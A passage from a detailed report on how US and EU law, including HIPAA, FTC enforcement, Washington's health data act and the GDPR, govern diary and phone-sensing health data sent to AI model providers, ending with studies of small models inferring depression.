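| A commercial mood app | Federal consumer protection law, the federal breach rule for health apps, and Washington's health data act | Its contract with the app's maker, part of the breach rule, and the parts of Washington's act on contractors |
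| Her own ChatGPT account | Federal consumer protection law, Washington's health data act and probably the breach rule | The same rules, since OpenAI runs both the service and the model |

### The clinic's app and HIPAA

HIPAA covers health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers such as clinics and doctors that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. It also covers their business associates, the companies that handle patient records on their behalf. A diary entry or sleep record doesn't come under HIPAA just because it concerns health. Most apps fall outside the law because people download them on their own and the maker isn't working for a clinic or insurer. This is usually true even if a user's therapist recommended the app.

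If a clinic offers the app, it needs a business associate agreement with the app's maker, and the maker needs one with the model provider. Each agreement must limit what the company may do with the records, require safeguards and breach reports, and have the company return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if feasible. A maker that sends patients' entries through an ordinary API account without such an agreement breaks the law even if nobody misuses the entries. Model providers' own agreements don't cover some features, such as batch jobs at Anthropic. The federal health department can fine business associates directly, but patients can't sue under HIPAA.

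HIPAA also gives Dana little say, because a clinic may use her records for treatment, and share them with a business associate for that purpose, without asking her. So although the clinic's app has the heaviest legal duties of the four, Dana may hear less about the model provider there than she would in a research study.

A clinic can take records out of HIPAA by de-identifying them in one of two ways. Under "safe harbor", the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates, email addresses, device numbers and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person. Under "expert determination", someone with the right statistical training concludes that the risk that the expected recipient could identify the person is very small, and documents the reasons. The clinic may attach a code such as P-117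 if it keeps the key to itself and doesn't derive the code from the person's details.

Safe harbor works poorly on diaries. In the earlier example, a 52-year-old with thyroid cancer wrote, "Buried Dad this morning, then straight home to bed." The clinic could keep the cancer type, the burial and the age, since only ages over 89 must be removed. It would have to remove the exact date, which does help. On the earlier assumptions, about 600 other survivors share the patient's age and cancer type, and about seven of them would have buried their father in the same year, compared with 0.02 on the same morning. But a live app sends the entry on the day it is written, so the time of the request reveals the date to the provider. The list of identifiers also covers only the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so a clinic could leave in the name of a friend like Maya.

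Expert determination can deal with such details because the expert has to consider what the recipient could look up, but the law sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk. An expert who approves diary text now also has to consider AI agents that search the web, like those Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum users.

### The university study

A psychology department that pays students to keep a diary is not usually acting as a health care provider, so HIPAA doesn't apply to Dana's study. If the team took records from the university's hospital, HIPAA would apply, and the team would need patients' written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The main federal rule is the Common Rule, which requires ethics review and informed consent for federally funded research on people. Many universities also apply it to their other studies.

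The Common Rule governs the university but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Each company's duties to Dana come from its contract with the university, to which she is not a party. Washington's health data act mostly leaves out such studies. It exempts personal data in research that follows the federal human-subjects rules. Its definition of health data also excludes data used in research that an ethics board approves and monitors, provided the board finds reasonable safeguards against risks such as re-identification. The FTC Act adds little because it generally gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, no power over non-profit organisations.

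Dana's protection in a study therefore depends on the board asking the right questions, such as how long the provider keeps prompts, because regulators probably won't ask them if the board doesn't.

### BetterHelp, GoodRx and broken promises

The FTC is the most important federal regulator for the mood app. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, and has used this power against health companies that HIPAA didn't cover.

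BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. According to the FTC, it promised at several points in the sign-up process to use or disclose health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. It then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also used people's history of therapy to find similar people and advertise to them.

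The final order, in July 2023, required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and barred it from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp must also get express consent before disclosing personal data to certain third parties for any reason, and must adopt a retention schedule (IAPP, *FTC finalizes $7.8M order against BetterHelp over sensitive data sharing*, 2023). The company said it understood the agency's wish to set new precedents around consumer marketing and was happy to settle (Axios, *FTC order bars BetterHelp from sharing data with social media platforms*, 2023).

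GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, settled with the FTC in February 2023. The FTC had accused it of "repeatedly" breaking a promise not to share personal health information with Facebook, Google and other advertisers, as Loyola University Chicago's *FTC has Health Apps and Wearable Tech Vendors in its Sight* recounts. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can fine one for breaking a specific rule. The rule it used against GoodRx was the Health Breach Notification Rule, which had been in force since 2009 but never enforced. It used the rule again in May 2023, against the fertility app Premom. BenefitsPRO's *New FTC rule requires digital health apps to notify users* (2024) reports allegations that Premom disclosed health data to Google and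 AppsFlyer without telling its users.

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to notify their users, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to make clear that it covers the developers of many health apps. A record counts if it can draw on several sources, so an app that combines diary entries with phone sensing very probably qualifies. A company's own unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, even without a hack. In *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine objected that the FTC was turning a rule about notifying people of breaches into privacy regulation for virtually all health and wellness apps, which is a fair description of the change. Tatum (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*,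 compares the GoodRx and Premom cases and discusses criticisms of the 2024 version.

### Does the FTC's reasoning reach a model provider?

All three cases were about advertising or marketing analytics, which the customers hadn't asked for. A mood app that sends Dana's entry to OpenAI to produce the estimate she requested is in a better legal position, especially if OpenAI doesn't train on the text. FTC orders commonly distinguish contractors that use data only on the company's instructions from other third parties. If the app's policy names the provider and its purpose, the FTC would have little to object to.

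An app that tells new users their journal is private and then sends every entry to another company may well be deceiving them, whatever that company does with the text. A disclosure buried in the privacy policy might not change that, because BetterHelp's promises appeared on the sign-up screens that people read.

Policies that mention outside AI services without naming them are the hardest to judge, and nine of the 25 app policies in the California audit did this. Under the breach rule, the question would be whether users had authorised the disclosure. The FTC chose not to define authorisation, explaining that it is "a fact-specific inquiry" (quoted by the law firm Carlton Fields). An app whose policy mentions only "AI services" is taking a risk if it lets a provider train on users' diaries, but the size of that risk will be unclear until the FTC brings such a case.

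The rule also requires a contractor that holds health data for an app, such as a model provider, to tell the app about breaches, and the app must then tell its users. If a fault like ChatGPT's in March 2023 exposed diary entries that an app had sent through the API, both companies would have to give notice.

Enforcement may be weaker than the rules suggest. On 9 September 2026, the FTC withdrew as "obsolete" its 2021 statement that the breach rule applied to health apps and connected devices, according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026). This changed little in law, because the 2024 amendments had replaced the statement and remain in force. But the agency's attention has moved to data brokers that give foreign adversaries, including China, access to sensitive data, which Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*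 (2026) lists as a new focus. A similar Justice Department rule applies to all organisations. It covers health data on more than 10,000 Americans, including coded records, so a large diary app would have to check the rule before switching to a model hosted by a Chinese company. A study the size of GLOBEM, with 497 students, would fall far below the threshold.

### What counts as health data in Washington

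The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Most of its duties took effect on 31 March 2024, and small businesses had three more months to comply. The act protects Washington residents and other people whose health data is collected in the state.

The act defines consumer health data as personal information that someone can reasonably link to a person and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", such as by machine learning. Dana's bedtime and her 21.3 hours at home therefore become health data when an app uses them to decide whether her depression has worsened. This is true even if the app is wrong, because the definition covers information that a company processes to associate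 a person with a condition.

According to the Washington Attorney General's Office, a record that someone bought toilet paper isn't health data, but information from an app that tracks digestion or perspiration is. The office also counts a shop's inferences about a customer's health from their purchases.

Washington's act defines de-identified data more strictly than HIPAA's safe harbor. It must not be reasonably possible to use the data to infer information about an identifiable person or to link the data to that person or their device. A diary with the name removed would be unlikely to meet that test. The company must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and it must bind every recipient to the same terms.

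### Separate consents and the model provider's role

A company may collect health data only with consent for a stated purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has asked for. Sharing the data needs separate consent, unless sharing is necessary to provide what the person asked for. Agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count as consent, nor does agreement obtained through deceptive design. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year, and the company can't require people to sign one to use its service.

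Someone who installs an app for AI mood estimates has asked for the estimates, so the app may not need separate consent to send their text to a model. The act also doesn't treat a disclosure to a processor, a company that handles data on another's behalf, as sharing. The disclosure must match the purpose the app gave when it collected the data, and a binding contract must limit what the processor does. OpenAI or Anthropic would normally be a processor when an app uses its API. If the provider went beyond the contract, for instance by training on diaries without permission, the act would treat it as responsible for the data in its own right. If the contract allowed training for the provider's benefit, the transfer would look much more like sharing and would probably need separate consent. It might also be a sale if the app received a discount in return.

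Washington's act requires an app's privacy policy to list the categories of third parties that receive health data, and users can ask for a list of the specific recipients. But a processor doesn't count as a third party, so a mood app that uses OpenAI as a processor can comply without telling Dana that it sends her diary there.

Her right to delete goes further, because an app that receives a deletion request must pass it on to its processors, which must delete their copies too. The app normally has 45 days to comply, and deleting data from backups can take up to six months. Ordinary API logs would be gone by then, but text that Anthropic flags and keeps for two years might not be. The act lets companies keep using data to detect or respond to fraud, malicious activity or crime, but they must prove that the exception applies. That would be difficult for a diary entry about suicidal thoughts,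 which is neither malicious nor criminal.

### The chatbot account

When Dana types the same entry into her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI decides how to use the text rather than following an app maker's instructions, so it can't claim to be only a processor. The act's restrictions on collecting and using health data therefore apply to it directly, to the extent that her words reveal her health.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's November change to training on health chats complies with Washington's act, which requires a company to get a person's affirmative consent before using health data for a purpose that its health data policy didn't disclose. The act describes consent as "a clear affirmative act", and a setting that is on by default is hard to describe that way. OpenAI might reply that it had already disclosed model improvement as a purpose, or that it removes identifying details before training.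 No court has decided the point, and the answer may depend on what each user saw and chose.

Federal law might also apply if OpenAI used conversations from before the change. In 2004, the FTC accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, of acting unfairly when it applied a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected. By this reasoning, a company can change its terms for data it collects later, but needs customers' permission to apply them to data it already has.

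### Lawsuits under the act

A violation of Washington's act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit puts the penalties at up to $7,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must also prove that the violation injured their business or property, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). This could be a serious obstacle for a diarist, whose main harm is likely to be embarrassment or distress. Orrick adds that the federal court hearing the first case had accepted a similar theory of harm in another case.

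That first case, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, began on 10 February 2025. The plaintiff alleges that Amazon's advertising code tracked people's precise locations through other companies' apps. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Beyond HIPAA*, a post on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, the code was in more than 10,000 apps. Amazon denied the allegations and told News From The States that it forbids app publishers from sending it health data and immediately discards any it receives by mistake. Frankfurt Kurnit doubted that the data fit the act's definition, because the complaint didn't allege that Amazon had connected a location to an individual or identified places such as clinics.

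McKay (2025), in *1 Year In, Firms Grapple With Scope Of Wash. Health Data Law*, lists related claims in the same court, *In re Amazon Ads SDK Litigation*. Law360's case page, *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), showed no ruling in June 2026, so companies still have no court interpretation of the act's main terms. A plaintiff suing a mood app could argue more easily than Maxwell that the data meets the act's definition of consumer health data, because the app infers a health status on purpose and shows it to the user.

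News From The States reports that critics of the act feared the right to sue would produce frivolous cases. One prominent case in the first year doesn't suggest a surge of lawsuits, though uncertainty about what the courts will accept may be discouraging other suits.

### The 2026 federal bill

Members of Congress have proposed a narrower national rule. The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* would forbid data brokers to sell or transfer people's health or location data, and forbid anyone else to sell or transfer such data to a broker. The bill covers inferred data, and its definition of health data includes health enquiries made through "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House version on 25 June 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on 13 July, according to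 congressional records.

The bill would do less for chatbot users than this wording suggests. It defines a data broker as a company that supplies other organisations, for something of value, with data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A mood app that sends Dana's diary to OpenAI for an estimate would not break the law, since OpenAI isn't a broker unless it passes such data on for gain. An app that sold her mood scores to a broker would break the law, as would a broker that resold them. But a chatbot company that sold its own users' health conversations to an advertiser might not break it, because the company collected them directly and the advertiser might not be a broker. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says in *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers* that the bill would also ban brokers from collecting the data, but the House text bans only selling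 and other transfers.

Civil penalties under the bill could reach 15% of the parent company's revenue for the previous year, and the FTC, state attorneys general and affected individuals could all sue. The bill would cover non-profits, give the FTC $1 billion, and leave nearly all state law in place. It would allow disclosures under HIPAA and disclosures that a person has validly authorised.

Warren argues that the need has grown "as more people enter their private health data into AI systems". Her office also points to brokers who sold location data on visitors to abortion clinics. According to her office, Warren and her allies introduced earlier versions in 2022 and 2024. Neither became law. All the sponsors of the 2026 version are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent. The bill went to committee in both chambers, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't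 pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### New York's veto and its second attempt

Nevada has a law similar to Washington's, but individuals can't sue under it. Virginia's, in force since July 2025, covers only reproductive and sexual health information, so it would protect a diary entry about a miscarriage but not one about insomnia. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots lets a chatbot's maker share users' health information with an outside contractor, such as an AI company, that the chatbot needs in order to work. Both must then follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if the maker were a clinic and the contractor its business associate. The law applies to chatbots that imitate therapy, so a diary app that only returns a mood score would probably fall outside it.

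New York's legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December. The bill would have gone beyond Washington's act by covering employees' data and data de-identified under HIPAA, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *New York Governor Vetoes NY Health Privacy Act*. It would also have made companies wait at least 24 hours before asking for consent. In her veto memo, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*, Hochul called the bill well-intentioned but so broad that it could create "significant uncertainty" about which information it covered.

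Industry had lobbied for the veto. A coalition of health care, technology and finance companies argued that the definitions were too wide and the limits on using data too burdensome, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies, said the bill would have raised costs and disrupted daily services largely unrelated to health care. In *Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*, the bill's sponsors, Krueger and Rosenthal (2025), accused Hochul of putting Big Tech ahead of New Yorkers, who wrongly believe that HIPAA protects all their health data.

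The industry's complaint has some force for a supermarket, which could struggle to tell when a shopping list becomes health data. It has much less force for a mood app, whose maker knows that it is estimating mental health. The sponsors are right that people misunderstand HIPAA, since Kwesi and colleagues found the same mistake among chatbot users.

Both houses of New York's legislature passed a revised bill in 2026, by 48 votes to 13 and 96 to 45, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The table compares the bill with Washington's act and draws partly on the law firm McDermott's *New York tries again to pass a consumer health privacy law* (2026).

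| | Washington's act | New York's 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Mood inferred from phone data | Health data | Health data |
| Uses beyond what the service needs | Consent, with a separate one for sharing | Separate authorisation, valid for up to a year |
| Selling the data | Only with a signed authorisation | Banned |
| Telling users about the model provider | Not required if it is a processor | The notice must give recipients or their categories, including service providers |
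| Deleting data the company no longer needs | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days |
| Who can sue | Attorney general and individuals | Attorney general only |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $7,500 | Up to $15,000 |

The sponsors dropped the 24-hour wait and a penalty of up to 20% of a company's New York revenue, and exempted research on human subjects. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, they also expanded the uses that need no authorisation to include "developing, improving, or repairing" a product the person has requested. An app maker could argue that training its own model on diaries improves the product, so this change may have removed much of the protection that matters most for hosted models.

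Governor Hochul had apparently neither signed nor vetoed the bill by early December 2026, when the New York Civil Liberties Union was still using its campaign page, *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, to ask people to write to her. If she signs the bill, it takes effect six months later.

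## European Union law: when coded health data is still personal data

European Union law depends much less than US law on who holds the data. The GDPR applies to clinics, universities, app makers and model providers alike, as long as someone can identify the person the data describe. If Dana's study ran at a Dutch university, the GDPR would cover her diary from the first evening. Whether the GDPR still applies is less clear once the university has replaced her name with P-117 and sent the text to a company in the United States.

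### The ban on using health data, and the ways around it

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data, which includes collecting, storing and sending it, unless an exception applies. A sensing study will usually rely on explicit consent, in which Dana expressly agrees to stated uses of her data. The main alternative is the exception for scientific research, which doesn't require consent but depends on a national or EU law that protects participants, so its scope varies by country. Dutch law allows research without consent only if asking for explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which a team that enrols Dana in person can hardly claim. German law allows it if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the participants'.

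An exception lifts the ban, but the university also needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a task in the public interest. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in December 2023 that processing health data requires both. Public universities often use the public-interest task as their ground and explicit consent as their exception.

Explicit consent covers only the person who gives it, so even if every participant had consented, the university would need the research exception to process a diary line about a parent's illness.

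### Whether sleep and location records count

The GDPR defines health data as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about their health status. The Court of Justice has read the GDPR's sensitive categories, which include health data, to cover information that can be inferred from a record. In August 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners, and the Court treated them as sensitive because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the inference is correct and whether or not the company wants to make it. In October 2024 it held that online orders from a German pharmacy were health data, even though the medicines needed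 no prescription and customers might have been buying for someone else.

These rulings cover Dana's bedtime and her 21.3 hours at home once a study uses them to estimate her depression. If the model wrongly labels her "worsened", that label is health data too. O'Dea and colleagues write that almost any phone-sensing data can be sensitive, and that movement measures have shown the strongest and most consistent links with depressive symptoms.

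It is less clear whether the same records are health data before anyone draws an inference from them. Read literally, the Court's reasoning could cover a map app's history that includes a clinic, or even a supermarket receipt. In 2015 the European data protection authorities suggested that step counts from a single walk are not health data if the app can't combine them with anything else. Five weeks of sleep, movement and screen use go well beyond that example. In the pharmacy case the Court accepted a probable link between the customer and the medicine, though a company could still object that the links between these records and depression are weak.

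### The Banco Popular comments

The Court of Justice of the EU gave its main ruling on coded data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down investors' holdings in Spain's Banco Popular and had the bank sold. It then had to decide whether it owed the investors compensation, and invited them to comment.

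People registered with proof of their identity and their investment, then commented through an online form that gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The Board received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and removed the duplicates. In June 2019 it used a secure server to send 1,104 comments to Deloitte, the firm that had valued the bank. Deloitte received the codes but no names, and only the Board could match the codes to the names.

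After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have named Deloitte as a recipient in its privacy statement. The Board replied that it had sent Deloitte no personal data, because Deloitte couldn't tell who had written the comments. The EU's General Court agreed with the Board in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

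The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's, and the Court interprets the two in the same way, so the ruling matters for universities and companies too.

### What the Court decided in September 2025

The Court first held that the comments related to their authors, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and so is necessarily closely linked to that person. The same must be true of a diary entry.

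The Court then rejected the EDPS's broadest argument, made in its published pleading (EDPS, 2025), that the comments would remain personal data even if Deloitte had no access to the table linking codes to names. It held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for another organisation that receives them. Lawyers often call this position the relative approach, as Chiara (2025) does in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*.

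Coded data is not personal data for the recipient only if the recipient cannot undo the coding while it controls the data and cannot identify the person in other ways, such as by checking the text against other information. The Court doesn't count methods that the law forbids or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The assessment must also consider the technology available at the time, so the same file may become personal data as identification gets easier.

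Coded data can also become personal data when they are passed on. If Deloitte had passed the comments to someone able to identify the people who wrote them, the comments would have been personal data for that transfer and for anything the recipient then did with them.

The Court held, however, that the duty to tell people about recipients arises when an organisation collects their data, and must be judged from that organisation's position. The Board knew who the authors were, so it had to tell them about Deloitte in its privacy statement, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court reasoned that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data, and that where the collection relies on consent, the consent's validity depends partly on their having received it.

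The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified the people who wrote the comments. It also did not need to consider the EDPS's argument that Deloitte, as a contractor, was in a different position from an independent company. The case went back to the General Court, but LaCasse's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* reports that the parties withdrew it and that the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025. An EDPS official told LaCasse that the ruling remained "fully valid and binding". So the test stands, but the EU courts never applied it to the comments in this case.

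### A Dutch study that sends coded diaries to the United States

Before Dana enrols, the university probably has to carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to participants. The GDPR requires one for processing that is likely to pose a high risk, including large-scale use of health data. A study of 100 students may not be large-scale, but under the authorities' guidelines, most cases that show two of nine warning signs also need an assessment. This study shows at least three, because it uses sensitive data, scores people and relies on new technology.

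The assessment also has to explain why the processing is necessary. Given the PULSE results, a team that only wanted to predict people's availability for support would struggle to justify sending diary text.

The university is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data, and the model provider is normally its processor. Their contract must limit the provider to the university's documented instructions and cover security, confidentiality, audits, the use of subcontractors, and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends. No such contract covers diary entries that a research assistant pastes into a personal chatbot account.

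At enrolment, the university must tell Dana who will receive her data, how long it will keep them and whether they will leave the EU. The GDPR counts a processor as a recipient, whereas Washington's health data act lets an app leave its processors out of its list of third parties. The university may describe the recipient by category, such as "a US company that runs an AI model". Under a January 2023 ruling, it normally has to name the company if Dana later asks. A team that chooses its provider after enrolment should write to participants before it sends the first prompt.

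Once the prompt is sent, the data in it may have a different legal status for the sender than for the company hosting the model. No court has applied the 2025 test to prompts, so the right-hand column is an estimate based on the Court's two conditions.

| Part of the prompt | For the university, which holds the key | For a provider without the key |
|---|---|---|
| One day's totals under the code P-117 | Personal data | Probably not personal data |
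| Five weeks of daily totals | Personal data | Arguable: the pattern may be unique, but the provider has little to match it with |
| Age, diagnosis and treatment history | Personal data | Depends on how rare the combination is |
| Diary entries, word for word | Personal data | Probably personal data |

The estimate for diary entries rests mainly on cost, since Lermen and colleagues' agents could name many forum users for a few dollars each. A provider could reply that most diarists are harder to trace and that its contract forbids trying to identify them. The Court referred to identification that the law prohibits, so it is unclear whether a contractual ban is enough. A university can avoid this dispute by treating the diaries as personal data both in its own hands and in the provider's.

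Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further legal basis. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework protect data adequately, so the university can check whether its provider is on the framework's public list. The General Court upheld that decision on 3 September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. If the provider isn't on the list, the university can use the Commission's standard contract clauses, but it must also assess whether US surveillance law would undermine them. The same rules apply if the text is stored in Europe but accessed from the United States, because the authorities treat that access as a transfer.

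These transfer rules might not apply if the provider can't identify Dana. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the authorities, warned the Court that coded data could then leave the EU without restriction. The Court answered that the data become personal again if they reach someone who can identify the person, but it didn't say how a sender should judge that in advance. Signing the clauses is a small burden compared with the consequences of misjudging it.

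If Dana withdraws her explicit consent, the university must normally erase the data it collected on that basis and pass the request on to the provider. National rules may let it keep data whose removal would seriously damage the research. Dana can also claim compensation for distress caused by a breach of the GDPR. She would have to prove the distress but, unlike under Washington's act, she wouldn't have to show an injury to her business or property.

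### A provider that keeps prompts for its own checks

If a processor decides for itself why personal data is processed, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that processing. This is relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep some text to detect misuse of their models and can hold flagged text for longer than the rest.

The companies can reasonably argue that short-term logging is part of the service. A processor has a duty to keep its systems secure, customers benefit from that, and a university that signs a contract describing 30 days of logs has arguably instructed the company to keep them. The argument is much weaker for flagged text. The provider applies its own usage policy, chooses how long to keep the text, and may be protecting people outside the study. It can also refuse the university's instruction to delete a flagged diary entry, which makes it look more like a controller.

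In a similar case about office software, the EDPS found in March 2024 that the European Commission, a Microsoft 365 customer, had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. It closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission changed its arrangements. The finding was against the customer, so universities that sign a provider's standard terms without reading the section on safety may run a similar risk.

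If the provider is a controller for flagged entries, it needs its own lawful ground and its own exception to the ban on processing health data. Its "legitimate interest" in preventing misuse can serve as the ground, but the exceptions include no equivalent. Dana's explicit consent would work only if it covered the provider's checks. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only when that person can't consent, and a diarist who writes about suicidal thoughts usually can. The exception for substantial public interest must be based on EU or national law.

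This gives providers a strong reason to want coded diaries to fall outside the definition of personal data, since a company that couldn't identify the writer would need no exception. The systems both companies introduced in 2026 reduce the problem more reliably, because the university, as the customer, holds and controls the stored text.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A working document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, summarises the main change. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. The Commission presented this as taking account of the Court's recent rulings, but its text went further than they did. Information would not become personal for its holder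 merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal.

Supporters emphasise cost savings and legal certainty. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the package as a whole is meant to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The 2025 ruling requires a fresh judgement for each recipient, so a research team or an app maker would find it useful to know in advance whether a coded file falls under the law.

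The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thought the new wording would create more doubt. In a joint opinion quoted by the IAPP, they wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to the Commission deciding which coded data fall outside the law, since that would let it set the law's scope. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

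The governments largely sided with the authorities. By February 2026 they had dropped the new definition from their draft, a deletion that EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later note from the Council of the EU describes a replacement, Article 29a, which would move the test of identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. The Board would then issue an opinion on when coding effectively prevents others from identifying people. According to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), a compromise draft of 3 September moved partly back towards the Commission's position. It stated that coded data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, but left the general definition unchanged.

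On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed their negotiating position, which keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament still had much to settle, as the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments in its *Ranking* (2026). In early December the GDPR's definition was unchanged, and the 2025 ruling still guided its interpretation.

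Businesses and their allies were disappointed. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the governments' version gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. That is a fair description of Article 29a, under which the Board would write the criteria. But the Commission's version would have given the same power to the Commission, so the dispute is partly about which body should hold it.

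For Dana's study, the versions differ less than the argument over them suggests. The university would hold the key under all of them, so it would still need an exception, a lawful ground and an honest notice. The provider would gain most from the Commission's version, particularly for sensor summaries. Under that version, it could treat its own copy of the summaries as outside the law even if it passed them to a contractor who could identify people. The status of diary text would remain doubtful under every version, because the test in each is whether the holder can realistically identify the writer.

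Two other parts of the package could matter more to people who type about their health. The first is a rule in the governments' position on AI and "legitimate interest". noyb, which is campaigning against the rule, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would let companies use almost any personal data for AI without asking. White describes the same position as requiring appropriate safeguards. The second would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, subject to safeguards. This would loosen the current ban on using health data, which applies even where a company has a legitimate interest.

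The Commission has also proposed a definition of scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines the term in its binding provisions. EDRi reported in March that the governments' draft had removed the definition, but Parliament could still bring it back. A broad definition might let the maker of a mood app describe its product development as research and seek the exception that universities use.

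## On-device models and other ways to send less

Laws and contracts govern what a company may do with Dana's diary entry after receiving it. A study or an app can also send the company less data, or none. The model can run on her phone or on the university's server. The provider can process her prompt inside a sealed machine that its staff can't see inside. The phone can also summarise the data or make them less precise before sending them.

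### A 2025 test of small models

Kirovska and Pejović (2025), in *The Reports of My Capabilities Are Greatly Exaggerated*, asked whether a language model small enough for a phone could infer depression from sensor data. As a stand-in for such a model, they used GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, so their test of a private method sent students' records to a hosted model and produced no figures for speed, memory or battery use on a phone. They chose GPT-4o mini because they estimated that it has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), similar to models that others have run on phones, but OpenAI has not published its size.

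Each prompt contained 14 days of data on a student's behaviour, such as activity, sleep and screen use, plus ten labelled examples. The model had to classify the student as depressed or not, with depression defined as a score of at least 3 out of 12 on a short questionnaire. The team tried eight wordings of the prompt and compared the results with those of a random forest, a conventional classifier that combines many decision trees.

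| Records | Always giving the commoner answer | GPT-4o mini | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students, Android | 68% | 44–60% | 76% |
| Dartmouth students, iPhone | 61% | 54–60% | 59% |
| GLOBEM | 51% | 52–54% | 78% |

A second task was to predict whether a student's score would be well above their own average a few days later. This happened about 13% of the time in the Dartmouth data, and 16% to 19% of the model's warnings were right, so they were barely better than random warnings.

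Kirovska and Pejović conclude that the task is beyond today's small language models. But they didn't test a larger model on the same records, and relied instead on another team's figures for larger models. Their results could equally mean that language models of any size are poor at reading tables of sensor data.

### A hosted and a self-hosted model on the same records

The closest comparison supports that second reading. Feng and colleagues compared three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, run on a server graphics card, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model forecast which of four levels of severity a Dartmouth student would report a week later. The forecasts were scored by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives the rare severe cases as much weight as the common normal ones. Qwen3 scored 0.44 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and so did GPT-4.1. A small network trained for the task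 scored 0.58, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.50.

The four models probably agreed so closely because their prompts included labelled examples. Without examples, the smallest and largest Qwen3 models classified every case as normal, while GPT-4.1 classified nearly every case as mild. With examples chosen for being recent or similar, all four improved to about the same level. They may have done little more than repeat the labels attached to the examples, which an app could do without a language model.

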